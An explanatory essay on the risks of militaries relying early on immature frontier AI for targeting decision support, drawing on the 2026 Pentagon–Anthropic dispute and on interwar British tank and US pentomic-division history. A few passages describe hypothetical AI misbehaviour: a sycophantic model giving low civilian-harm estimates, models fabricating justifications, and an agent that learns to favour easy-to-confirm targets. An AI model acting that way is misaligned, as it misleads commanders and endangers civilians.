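# Risks of militaries committing early to immature frontier AI systems

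## What AI decision support is and what counts as committing early

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, rank or recommend information and options for a human who decides. Armed forces use it in command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces) and in choosing what to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision support to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand as large decision trees. Developers now mostly train such systems on data. The newest systems use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are mostly large language models and agents built on them. In late 2024 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks.

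The best-known American system is Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or specialized field, use it to analyze intelligence and operations data. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such software because a person still authorizes the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the person chooses among options the software has already framed.

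Adopting AI decision-support software too late can leave a force fighting more slowly than its enemy, but a force can also come to depend on the software too early, before anyone has shown that it works in war. Telling these mistakes apart requires knowing where the software is used in a headquarters' work and how hard it would be to stop using it.

### One target, from detection to strike

In the targeting process, a military finds and identifies a possible target, estimates the harm a strike would cause, reviews whether the strike is legal, approves it, carries it out and assesses the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the process into six phases. First, the commander sets objectives. Staff then develop and prioritize targets, and work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect. The commander approves targets and assigns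 forces, units plan and fly the mission, and analysts assess the result.

Analysts trying to identify a hostile militia's headquarters might start with a drone photograph of a building with trucks in the yard. Image software marks the trucks, but they prove little, so the analysts look for intercepted calls, older reports and the building's entry in the target database. Software can merge these into one file. If it attaches calls from one address to the house next door, the error carries into every later step.

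The wider intelligence community then vets the target by verifying the intelligence behind the file. Staff also validate it by checking whether it still matters to the enemy and whether an attack would comply with the law of war, and they repeat these checks until the strike happens or the target is dropped. The building may end up on a no-strike list. If it remains a target, staff rank it against all other targets, which software can also do, and send the prioritized list to the joint force commander.

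Planners then pick a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A sample target card in a slide deck by Van Hoofstat (2018) lists a headquarters as the target and a Mk-82 bomb as the weapon. The card shows two figures beside the harm estimate, "D:250" and "N:12", and lower down the restriction "Night time attack only". Language models now write summaries of such information for commanders. If D and N stand for casualties by day and by night, as the restriction suggests, a summary that left out the restriction would hide the difference between 12 casualties and 250.

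All this assumes that staff have time. Air Force doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, where staff can build the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where they find the target too late to do so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical dynamic case that uses frontier AI at every step. AI agents combine intercepts, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and a harm estimate for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The new option uses a bomb with a larger blast radius and comes with a revised harm estimate, which the commander and a military lawyer weigh against the chance that the target escapes. By then one program has merged the records, ranked the targets, and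 drafted and summarized the plan, and the people with authority see its output under time pressure.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

Wood and colleagues argue that public debate should distinguish between kinds of AI system, since the faults of one kind often do not carry over to another. Much of that debate treats them all as one thing.

An image classifier labels what appears in sensor images, and it tends to fail when the scene differs from its training pictures. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes an older test of an experimental algorithm for finding surface-to-surface missiles. Developers had trained it on a sensor's view of a single missile at an oblique angle, and testers then showed it several missiles from nearly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. The result is weak evidence of how often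 a 2026 classifier errs, but it shows why a confidence score can be trusted only as far as test conditions match real ones.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present false information with confidence, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add sycophancy, which means giving people the answer they seem to want. In a strike cell, a sycophantic model could give a low estimate of harm because a high one would be inconvenient. Someone might notice an image recognition error, such as a box drawn around a tree instead of a tank, just by looking at the image, but a language model's errors are written in fluent prose, so someone has to check the sources to find them.

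An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as searching a database, running a calculation and drafting a plan from the result. Its mistakes can compound because each step relies on the previous result being correct. It can also pursue a goal slightly different from the one its users intended. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that learns in training to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. The Pentagon was not using Claude as an agent in March 2026. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as closer to a chatbot that sat on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Evidence about chatbots does not settle whether an agent is fit for use in the same headquarters.

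### Immature at which level

A system is immature if nobody has yet shown that it works reliably with its real users, data, networks and opponents, no matter how capable its AI component is on its own. The weakness can be in the model, the system around it, or the organization that uses both.

Engineers usually express maturity in technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, and the Pentagon adopted readiness assessments in the 1990s. The Department of Defense scale begins with basic principles and reaches laboratory tests of components at level 4. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a "relevant" environment, one that simulates the most important and most stressful features of real use. At level 7 the prototype works in an operational environment, at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked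 in actual missions. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, sets level 6, or preferably 7, as the point at which a technology is ready to go into a product.

The scale fits military AI badly in some respects. It rates each technology separately, so high scores do not show that the parts work together. In 2006, researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed rating every connection between components on a separate integration scale and calculating a system readiness level from both sets of ratings. GAO notes that this method has a much shorter record of use. Pure software is also hard to rate because assessors have no physical object to observe.

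Under GAO's rules, a proven technology needs a fresh assessment when it is used for a new purpose or in a new environment. A language model that office workers rely on every day is at roughly readiness level 9 for office work, but it needs a new assessment for use in a targeting cell.

A very capable model can therefore be part of an immature system. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government computers. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, also offers frontier models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the official said it lacked a programming interface, a way to build agents and access to the inbox. This is one person's impression of desk work, where poor integration wastes time. In targeting, it can lead to a mistaken strike. For example,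 if the database entry for a building is years out of date, even the best model will describe what the building used to be.

Organizational immaturity is harder to see. Users of Claude had learned by trial and error which of its outputs needed a second look, but a new model fails in different places. Kahn expected a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence does not warrant it, in the first months after a switch. An organization therefore loses some of its maturity whenever its model changes, and models change often in this industry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that staff who defer to recommendations day after day may gradually lose the ability to make the assessment themselves.

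### Trying, using alongside, committing

A force tries a system when it runs the system in exercises or a pilot unit and no operation depends on the outcome. It uses the system alongside the old method when the output informs real operations and trained people still practice the old method. It commits when it reorganizes units around the system, drops the old method, or plans operations that cannot go ahead without the system. Commitment is early if it happens before the system is mature.

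These degrees of commitment differ in how easily they can be reversed. A commitment is reversible if, the day after the system failed, the staff could do the job by the older method, with people who still know how and equipment that still works. That older method is the fallback. A force with a good fallback can use an immature system quite widely and lose little when it breaks.

Commitment can build up without anyone ordering it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems. Reducing the number of old systems is sensible, but it also removes a fallback unless somebody keeps the old tools and skills in working order.

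In 2026 a contract dispute unexpectedly tested whether the Pentagon could reverse its commitment to an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that until early that year, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In late February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

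Replacing the model itself was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. The dependence lay in what people had built around it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude. Users warned in March that replacement might take a year and a half, according to the trade outlet Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). That estimate was too long if the official figures are right. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven's share had moved months earlier. Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's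 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had every reason to describe the move as a success. Even if his account is accurate, the episode shows only that the Pentagon could replace one frontier model with others in roughly half a year, during a war, with rival companies eager to step in. The Pentagon did not have to show that a targeting staff could work without any such model. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. A second supplier does protect against a company that refuses, fails or falls behind, but not against a weakness that all the models share.

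### The argument for waiting, and its opposite

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against early commitment in *The Case for Caution*, published in December 2025. Plummer (2025) does not oppose military AI, only redesigning formations and doctrine (a force's agreed and taught way of fighting) around it now.

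Plummer argues that US forces have repeatedly reorganized around technologies that then disappointed, such as with the Army's atomic-age divisions of the 1950s and its Future Combat Systems program of the 2000s. Another of Plummer's examples, the AirLand Battle doctrine of the late Cold War, fits this argument less well, since Plummer also calls it arguably one of the most successful doctrinal updates in modern American history. Early doubts about a technology can also be wrong. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system GPS in 1977 because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly every US military platform now depends on GPS, but that reliance grew gradually as the military gained experience with the system and engineers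 fixed its faults.

The next premise is that such changes are hard to undo. Budgets, command relationships and supply systems all change to fit a new organization, and by Plummer's account the atomic-age experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions in the meantime. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because if reorganizing were easy to reverse, a force could try it and go back if it failed.

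Plummer then argues that AI is unreliable in contested conditions. Language models invent facts, simple camouflage defeats computer vision, and in one test marines hid inside a cardboard box to get past an autonomous system's sensors. Commercial success is weak evidence to the contrary, because companies have plentiful data, face no enemy, and lose time or revenue when they fail. The examples of model failures will become outdated faster than the rest of the argument. Missing data and deliberate deception are battlefield problems that better models only partly solve.

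Plummer concludes from these premises that the Pentagon should use AI where it is proven (intelligence and data analysis, logistics, training and administration) and wait to reorganize until operators have shown they trust the tools. In the meantime, Plummer argues, it should replace outdated computer systems, expand field experiments, and keep any AI system out of the chain of steps that leads to a strike until an independent team has tried to break it. This boundary is hard to draw in practice because intelligence analysis produces the target list, so a tool Plummer approves for analysis can shape a strike as much as one used in the strike process itself. Wood and colleagues similarly note that software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets can make the same error, and that the two differ in what people do with the output.

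The opposing view is that delay is the greater danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument to commanders in a strategy memorandum issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Stanley applies the same reasoning to existing methods and calls the way the military has always worked the riskiest course of all.

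## British tank brigades, 1919–1942: an innovation that weakened an army

The British army adopted armored warfare early. It sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, and in 1927 it assembled the world's first fully mechanized brigade, the Experimental Mechanized Force. Over the next decade it built armored brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks. These brigades lost repeatedly to German troops in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, often when the Germans had fewer tanks. Tuck (2023), who teaches strategy at King's College London, describes the army's concept of war as highly innovative but largely unsuited to the war it had to fight.

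### More to defend, less to defend it with

By 1920 the army had shrunk from about 3.5 million men to some 350,000, while the empire it policed had grown to about a quarter of the world's land. The army also faced an insurgency in Ireland, and from 1925 Britain guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume there would be no major war for ten years, and ministers kept extending that assumption until 1932. Even after rearmament began, most of the new money went to the air force and navy.

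By 1918 the army had learned to break German trench lines by combining arms. Artillery fired a curtain of shells that crept forward ahead of the infantry, tanks advanced with the infantry, and aircraft helped the gunners find their targets. This took a great many men and guns. Two army officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, believed that fast tanks could do most of the job alone by driving around the enemy's front and wrecking the headquarters and supply depots behind it. The infantry would follow to hold the ground. Fuller reckoned that one mechanized division would be worth at least four existing divisions.

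The flanking move was older than the tank force. HistoryNet traces it to Edmund Allenby's cavalry in the First World War and notes that both sides practiced a wide turning movement in the army's 1925 maneuvers. Leaving the other arms behind was the radical part. The historian David French judges that by the end of the 1920s the army had all but given up on permanent formations that mixed tanks, infantry and guns. It made a tank brigade permanent in 1933. The last armored division it designed before the war had a single infantry battalion, and wartime experience eventually led the army to raise that to four.

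### What the exercises showed

The army tested the idea, and the results were discouraging. In 1927 the Experimental Mechanized Force had to seize high ground before an infantry division and a horsed cavalry brigade did. The infantry marched through the night and got there first. The following year the same division, with some tanks, armored cars and extra guns, fought the mechanized force to a stalemate. In a 1934 exercise, the tank brigade and its supporting troops had three days to get behind an infantry division and destroy its supply and command centers. The defenders sent motorized units behind the attackers and blocked their retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

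Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander, George Lindsay. Lindsay wanted a mixed mobile division, so his failure helped Percy Hobart, who wanted tank brigades to operate with as few attached units as possible. Liddell Hart had already complained that umpires marked anti-tank guns with flags, which cost almost nothing, while no infantry division could afford enough real guns.

These objections had some merit. The director of the 1928 exercises had designed them to expose the armored force's limits. The force also lacked suitable vehicles, and the head of the army, George Milne, admitted that there had been no money for the experiments he wanted. Even so, the tank enthusiasts used the tests' flaws only to explain away bad results, when those flaws should equally have made them less confident that tanks could fight alone. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists confirmation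 bias and motivated reasoning among the causes of excessive faith in new weapons, and both fit this episode.

An exercise could show how often tanks broke down, which happened even on short journeys. It could also show whether slow and fast vehicles could stay together, whether commanders could control a moving force, and whether an opponent had time to lay mines across its path. But nobody fired live rounds, so the umpires had to guess how many tanks a hidden gun would destroy. An exercise also could not show how many such guns Germany would buy or how its army would use them.

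The army ran each big exercise only once, with a different force, task and opponent each time, so anyone who disliked a result could blame something other than the concept being tested. It could have learned more from the same land and vehicles by giving a mixed force and an all-tank force the same task several times, under different commanders. Tuck cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's finding that better outcomes tend to accompany fewer changes and more rigorous testing of hypotheses.

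The exercises had pointed to the main danger. Mines and anti-tank guns trapped tanks in 1934, seven years before they did so in Libya. Wirtz argues in Military Strategy Magazine (2023) that only combat can show whether an innovation succeeds, but this is right only about how large the gain or loss will be.

### The German army kept its older methods

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from owning tanks. Its officers practiced with dummy tanks and at a secret school in the Soviet Union. They also considered radical ideas such as a small, highly mobile professional army and a guerrilla war against invaders, but dropped those two as unworkable.

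The Germans settled on a faster version of what they had done in 1918. A panzer (armored) division combined tanks with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, which all trained together. When enemy tanks appeared, German tanks would often withdraw and lure them toward a hidden line of guns. The early panzer divisions also had too many tanks in proportion to everything else, but their infantry and gunners knew how to work with tanks, which made the fault easier to correct.

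Most of the German army never mechanized. Tuck points out that it used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had used in the First. An army that still depended on horses beat one that had committed to mechanization, which is evidence against ranking armies by how modern they look.

### Gazala, May and June 1942

In May 1942 the Eighth Army, the British-led force in the desert, held a line south from Gazala, on the Libyan coast west of Tobruk. It had about 110,000 men and 843 tanks. The German general Erwin Rommel attacked with 90,000 men and 560 tanks, 228 of them Italian. British infantry brigades held fortified positions behind minefields, but some positions were too far apart to help one another. The armored brigades waited in the rear for a battle between tanks.

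On the night of May 26, Rommel led his mobile divisions around the southern end of the line. The next morning they caught several British brigades one at a time and scattered them before others could help. The attack stalled as new American-built Grant tanks destroyed many German tanks and fuel and water ran low. Rommel's troops had to dig in with British minefields behind them, in an area soldiers called the Cauldron.

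The Eighth Army did not launch its main counterattack until June 5. The opening bombardment fell short of the main German positions. Infantry took their first objectives, but the tanks that advanced beyond them ran into massed guns and pulled back. Farther north, a brigade of 70 heavier tanks attacked a ridge and lost about 50 of them to mines and anti-tank fire. German armor struck back that afternoon and overran much of the infantry and artillery that the British tanks had left exposed.

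By the evening of June 13 the Eighth Army had only about 70 working tanks. Tobruk surrendered on June 21 with some 33,000 men. In all, the British side lost about 50,000 men killed, wounded or captured, and had 1,188 armored vehicles damaged or destroyed. The vehicle count is higher than the number of tanks at the start because it includes repairable damage and vehicles that arrived during the battle. The Germans lost about 3,400 men and had 400 armored vehicles damaged or destroyed, while the Italians lost 3,000 men and 125 tanks.

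Separation had weakened the British infantry too. Its commanders had come to see tanks as the main defense against other tanks, so they wanted armor close by, which helped scatter the armored brigades. But infantry with the right weapons and training could protect itself. About 3,700 Free French troops held Bir Hakeim, at the southern end of the line, for two weeks with mines, field guns and anti-tank guns, and beat off an Italian tank attack on the first morning.

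Claude Auchinleck, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, partly blamed the defeat on the armor's failure to cooperate closely with infantry and artillery. In July, at El Alamein in Egypt, his gunners massed their fire and stopped Rommel's advance. But British attacks still suffered from poor cooperation between tanks and infantry. Infantry captured ground at night, the tanks failed to arrive by morning, and German armor overran the infantry.

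Bernard Montgomery took command of the Eighth Army in August and spent much of the next two months rehearsing infantry, gunners, engineers and tank crews together. In October he attacked at El Alamein with a heavy bombardment and a step-by-step infantry advance, much like the attacks of 1918. The Eighth Army won in 12 days with about 13,000 casualties, close to what Montgomery had forecast. But it also had roughly twice as many tanks as its enemy, including newer American models, and Rommel was desperately short of fuel. The victory is therefore weaker evidence for the older methods than the fighting in July, when the army improved its defense before most of those advantages arrived.

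### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, uses the desert war to explain how innovation can make an army worse. Kuo sets out the theory in the dissertation *Military Magic*, which George Washington University posted in 2022, and in an article in *International Security* the same year.

The process starts when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The interwar British army was in this position, with too little money to build something new while keeping what it had, and too many duties to wait.

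Senior officers are then tempted to gamble on a radically new capability, because ordinary improvements will not close the gap. For the British, that capability was the all-tank brigade, which seemed to offer more fighting power with fewer men. With no spare money, the service funds the new capability by cutting older ones. The British army let the skills it had used in 1918 to coordinate infantry, artillery and tanks decay, a loss that looked like progress under the theory of armored warfare.

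When war comes, the new capability cannot complete the mission alone, and the enemy attacks the weaknesses that the old capability used to cover. The troops then have to relearn the older methods while fighting, as the Eighth Army did in 1942.

In Kuo's argument, an innovation strengthens an army only if it creates more combat power than it destroys. Whether it does depends on the enemy. In the winter of 1940–41 a small British force routed a much larger Italian army in Egypt and Libya, and HistoryNet credits the wide flanking tactics of the interwar years. But heavy tanks and infantry broke into the Italian camps together, and the column that first cut off the retreat at Beda Fomm in February 1941 included infantry and anti-tank guns. The Italians also had poor tanks and low morale. Their defeat was therefore little evidence of how tanks would fare if they attacked German guns on their own.

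The condition defines harm, but nobody can calculate the sum before a war. In peacetime, outsiders can see the pressure on a service and the capabilities it is giving up. The British army committed to tanks early and let its fallback decay. Its tank purchases were less of a warning than the fact that its infantry and artillery were forgetting how to fight beside tanks.

### Other explanations for the defeats

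The most familiar alternative explanation, Rommel's generalship, cannot account for the British doing better while he was still in command. But British leadership did change that summer, and poor command clearly mattered at Gazala, where the Eighth Army took more than a week to organize its main counterattack, giving the Germans time to prepare their guns. The delay does not explain why British tanks then attacked those guns with so little help, although better generals might have noticed the problem sooner.

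Tank quality is harder to dismiss as a cause of British defeats. Aberystwyth University's *From Matildas to MBTs* describes Britain's armored force of 1939 as technologically backward. Many British tanks broke down easily, and their standard gun fired solid shot, which was effective against armor but not against dug-in gun crews. This made artillery support more necessary, so the technical and tactical weaknesses made each other worse. At Gazala the Eighth Army had more than 150 Grants, whose larger gun fired explosive shells. These better tanks helped, but the army still lost, so tank quality was not the whole problem.

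Lack of money, which leaves armies poorly trained, does not fully explain Britain's problems with tanks. For most of the period the Germans had even less experience with real tanks, and they still developed a better way to use them. But they also had one main task, a land war in Europe, and after 1933 a government that spent heavily on rearmament. Because of these differences, comparing the two armies cannot isolate the effect of how each one innovated.

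Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, offers the sharpest challenge to Kuo. Searle finds that British armored doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935, when the army suppressed a new tank training manual. The army also put the cavalry into tanks instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps, and replaced a coordinated set of manuals with scattered pamphlets. In Searle's account, the army did harm by abandoning a sound development, whereas Kuo thinks the development itself was going wrong.

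The desert fighting counts against part of Searle's explanation, because former cavalry regiments and regiments of the old tank corps fought in much the same way. Searle's point about the loss of coordinated manuals is more convincing. It is also compatible with Kuo's theory, because without shared instructions, infantry, gunners and tank crews had even less chance of learning to work together. The main disagreement is over whether British doctrine was still sound in 1935, which would be hard to reconcile with Kuo's view that the fatal gamble came in the 1920s. The Royal Tank Corps was already planning for brigades of tanks alone by 1935, which favors Kuo.

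### How common is harmful innovation?

One well-documented British failure does not show that such failures are common. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen reported that an extensive search had found no clear-cut case of bad innovation in the US military, and that the American mistakes he did find all seemed to come from failing to innovate. Andrew Krepinevich goes further, arguing in a 2023 book that disruptive innovation determines the fates of great powers (reviewed in Overy, *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, 2024).

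Rosen's finding is good evidence against treating every bold reform as a likely disaster, but weaker evidence that bold reforms are safe. Adam Grissom's 2006 review of the field found that scholars tended to count a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective, which leaves failures out of the sample. A harmful reform can also escape notice if the service reverses it before a war. Successful innovations, such as the German panzer division, do not contradict Kuo, who accepts that innovation often helps.

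*Military Magic* tests Kuo's own theory on only three comparisons, and Kuo was still completing a book on the subject, according to the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025). But two of the comparisons are American. One covers how the US Navy and Air Force prepared for strategic air warfare before the Korean War, and the other covers the Army's divisions of the 1950s and 1960s. If Kuo is right that innovation did harm in either, Rosen's search missed a case.

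## The US Army's atomic-age divisions, 1956–1963

In October 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, announced the reform that created the divisions in Kuo's study. Taylor expected both sides in a European war to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and he wanted divisions that could survive there. Each new division had five main fighting units and its own atomic weapons, so he called it "pentomic." By mid-1958 all 15 Army divisions had converted. The Army chose a replacement three years later, and no pentomic division ever fought a battle.

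### Five battle groups in place of three regiments

From 1939 an American infantry division had three regiments of three battalions each. As Williams (2022) explains in *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army*, the commander could send two regiments forward and hold the third in reserve. This was dangerous against an enemy with atomic weapons, because one bomb could stop the attack and another could destroy the reserve.

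Taylor replaced the three regiments with five battle groups. Each had up to five rifle companies, a headquarters company and a mortar battery, which made it larger than a battalion and smaller than a regiment. It replaced both, so infantry company commanders reported directly to the battle group commander.

In defense, a division would hold a sector of 20 to 25 kilometers, with two battle groups in front, two behind them and one in reserve. One variant left gaps of three to five miles between strongpoints, with only surveillance and long-range fire to cover them. Every group had to be able to fight in all directions. An enemy would have to gather his forces to overrun a group, and the division could then hit them with an atomic rocket. In attack, the groups would come together, pass through the hole an atomic strike had made, and scatter again.

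Taylor told Congress that the infantry division would shrink from about 17,500 soldiers to 13,800, and the airborne division from 17,087 to about 11,500. Armored divisions changed little. Smaller divisions were easier to fly overseas. According to *The Airborne Mafia* (2025), a history of the former paratroop commanders who led the Army in these years, just over 400 flights could lift all five battle groups, while the assault elements of the old division had needed 620.

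### Earlier tests pointed toward larger divisions

The Army had been studying atomic tactics for several years by then. General James Gavin, who took command of a corps in Germany in December 1952, worked on them there in map exercises and maneuvers. *Creating Deterrence for Limited War* (Trauschweizer 2006) reports that Gavin came to favor small, widely spread battle groups but thought a division of such groups would need more soldiers than the existing one. *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, from the Army's professional association, AUSA, reports that other Army studies also found that atomic war would take more troops.

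Field tests led to the same conclusion. In February 1955 the Army tested an infantry division of 13,500 soldiers, with seven battalions under three intermediate headquarters. It was more flexible than the old division, but it could not keep fighting for long, its staffs were too small, and it lacked artillery and anti-tank weapons. Planners added people to fix these faults. By the end of that year, when the division took part in Sage Brush, an exercise in Louisiana with more than 100,000 soldiers, it had grown to 17,027. Its commander, George Lynch, still thought the improvements were too small to justify the change, and wanted to keep the old structure and enlarge it to 21,678.

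Taylor rejected the tested design in April 1956 because he wanted smaller divisions that had their own atomic weapons. On June 1 he approved, as a long-term goal, an Army War College proposal for a division of only 8,600 soldiers in five battle groups. Critics in the Army objected that the division had too little armor and artillery and could not last in a long fight. Garrison Davidson, who ran the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, worried that officers would learn to think only about atomic war. Taylor had him replaced in July, and the college rewrote its whole curriculum for atomic combat.

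The 101st Airborne Division tested a version with five battle groups. Trauschweizer writes that it tested one unit at a time, without a large field exercise, although *The Airborne Mafia* mentions a massive test called Jump Light. The new division suited short airborne assaults, but its light guns lacked range and killing power, its supply system worked worse than the old one, and it had too few people to run its base and stay ready for combat. The test director asked for a tenth more soldiers, and the division's leaders asked for heavier howitzers. Higher headquarters refused the howitzers because they would not fit the airlift plan. The final version, adopted in 1958, had more mortars but no additional soldiers.

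### An experiment on the whole Army

The Army reorganized the infantry without waiting for that final version. It published the infantry organization in December 1956, and the first infantry division in Germany had converted by July 1957. President Eisenhower asked the Army to treat the new structure as an experiment, but by then Taylor had already ordered all infantry divisions to reorganize. Officially, the Army was running a five-year field trial, but after the last division converted on June 30, 1958, it had no division of the old type left to compare with the new one or to fall back on.

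The Army also had not settled how the new divisions would fight. In the fall of 1956, Army staff planned a demonstration of a full battle group at Fort Benning, Georgia, to convince officials that ground forces still mattered. One planning paper noted that the Army would first have to work out how the participating troops were supposed to fight. The Army did not issue a new edition of its main field manual between 1954 and 1962. The staff college submitted a draft in 1958, but headquarters sent it back for complete revision. Williams adds that battle groups trained mostly for conventional war, on the expectation that they would adjust to atomic tactics when needed.

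Testing in the field also interfered with readiness. Bruce Clarke, who took command of US Army forces in Europe in October 1960, held that exercises should train soldiers, not test unit structures. That was sensible for an army a few hours' drive from its enemy. But the Army had adopted the structure before finishing the trials, so it could find the structure's faults only in front-line divisions.

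### Radios, trucks and aircraft

A division commander now had to direct five battle groups as well as artillery, tanks and a reconnaissance squadron, all over longer distances than before. Gavin had foreseen that a battalion would need as much communications equipment as a whole division had carried in the Second World War. Radios with enough channels did not exist. In September 1958 Clyde Eddleman, who commanded the US Seventh Army in Germany, admitted that the Army could not get the full benefit of the concept with the equipment it had.

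Battle group commanders, one level down, were overloaded in the same way. Colonel James Shepherd, who taught at the staff college, argued in 1956 that a battle group commander already controlled so many companies that one attached tank company would be too much. Removing battalion commanders also left a wide gap in experience between the head of a battle group and the captains below.

The design required troops to scatter and gather quickly, yet most of the infantry had no vehicles. The division had enough armored carriers to move one of its five battle groups at a time. It could move a second by using every light truck in its transportation battalion, but the other three had to walk.

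The plan also relied on transport aircraft that the United States did not have. Gavin thought even 20,000 aircraft might not be enough for the Army alone, since every combat plane would need about fifty others to carry supplies. Any airfield inside a battle group's position would also have been an excellent target for a Soviet atomic weapon.

In the 1957 fiscal year, according to *The Airborne Mafia*, the Army devoted more than 43% of its research and development spending to missiles and atomic weapons, compared with 4.5% to vehicles and 4% to aircraft. It funded the weapons that had inspired the new division but neglected much of what the division needed in order to move.

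### Supply and staying power

The Army cut 3,400 soldiers from each infantry division in Germany, mostly from support units. Only 450 came from the front-line infantry. In November 1958 General Williston Palmer told Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, that the Army had already cut its logistical forces "below the safety point".

Dispersed troops are harder to supply than concentrated ones. Large depots would invite atomic attack, and without depots, troops would depend on same-day deliveries. Planners considered a network of small supply points near the front, each holding enough for three days. This would work only if deliveries arrived on schedule, and the Army lacked the trucks. A 1959 logistics study projected that the Seventh Army would retreat slowly for 20 to 30 days and then defend for at least three months, perhaps as long as 18 months. *The Airborne Mafia* concludes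 that the Army never solved the supply problem before it abandoned the design.

The divisions also lost artillery. An infantry division gave up three howitzer battalions and received one mixed battalion with howitzers and Honest John rockets, some of which could fire atomic warheads. In February 1958 the Seventh Army put 125,000 troops through Exercise Sabre Hawk. Clarke, then the Seventh Army's commander, reported afterward that the divisions had too little conventional and atomic firepower. They had also lost the ability to mass their guns under one commander, the great strength of American artillery in the Second World War and Korea. In 1960 the Army increased the number of soldiers in division artillery by nearly a quarter.

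Atomic weapons could make up for missing howitzers only if commanders could use them in time. After a large exercise in Bavaria in February 1961, observers found that the Army still had no doctrine for choosing nuclear targets and lost too much time getting permission to fire.

### What an untested division can reveal

The pentomic structure came closest to war in 1958, when the United States intervened in Lebanon. The Army sent one reinforced airborne battle group of about 2,200 soldiers from Germany, leaving its parent division without a fifth of its infantry. This shows that a battle group could deploy by itself, but not how a division would have fought.

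The record is clear on trucks, radio channels and days of supply, which could be counted without combat. It supports a fairly confident judgment that the new infantry division would have been weaker than the old one in a long conventional war. A 1963 Army study found that the new division had less conventional firepower than the divisions of the Second World War and Korea.

How the new division would have performed under atomic attack is much less certain. The old division, with its massed regiments, might have fared worse. The exercises could not settle the question, because umpires at Sage Brush left out casualties from fallout, and controllers in the Bavarian exercise erased all nuclear effects and losses after six hours to keep the training going. Williams also argues that in war games, any use of battlefield atomic weapons quickly grew into a large nuclear exchange. If so, the kind of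 war the division was designed for would probably have ended too soon for its design to matter.

Some of the testimony should be discounted. General Harold Johnson said in 1964 that the division would have had trouble "fighting its way out of a wet paper bag", but the Army had abandoned the design by then. Continental Army Command, which oversaw training and organization in the United States, rated the division well suited to both atomic and conventional war, but it had designed the division itself. The complaints from Germany in 1958 deserve more weight because they came from officers who would have had to fight with these divisions.

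### The West German army chose brigades

West Germany's new army faced the same Soviet forces on the same ground, and its generals also expected atomic war. They had special reason to think about it, because umpires in a NATO air exercise in June 1955 simulated 355 nuclear explosions in two days, most of them over West Germany. The umpires estimated that 1.7 million German civilians would have died, not counting radiation.

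The Germans had first organized their divisions on American lines. After exercises in 1957 and 1958, they chose a structure based on brigades. An infantry division had two infantry brigades and one tank brigade, and an armored division had the reverse. Each brigade had its own artillery battalion and logistics, so it could fight alone for some time. The Germans kept battalions but made them smaller, cutting a tank battalion from 77 tanks to 54. This structure let troops spread out without one commander having to control everything. The infantry was to ride in armored vehicles.

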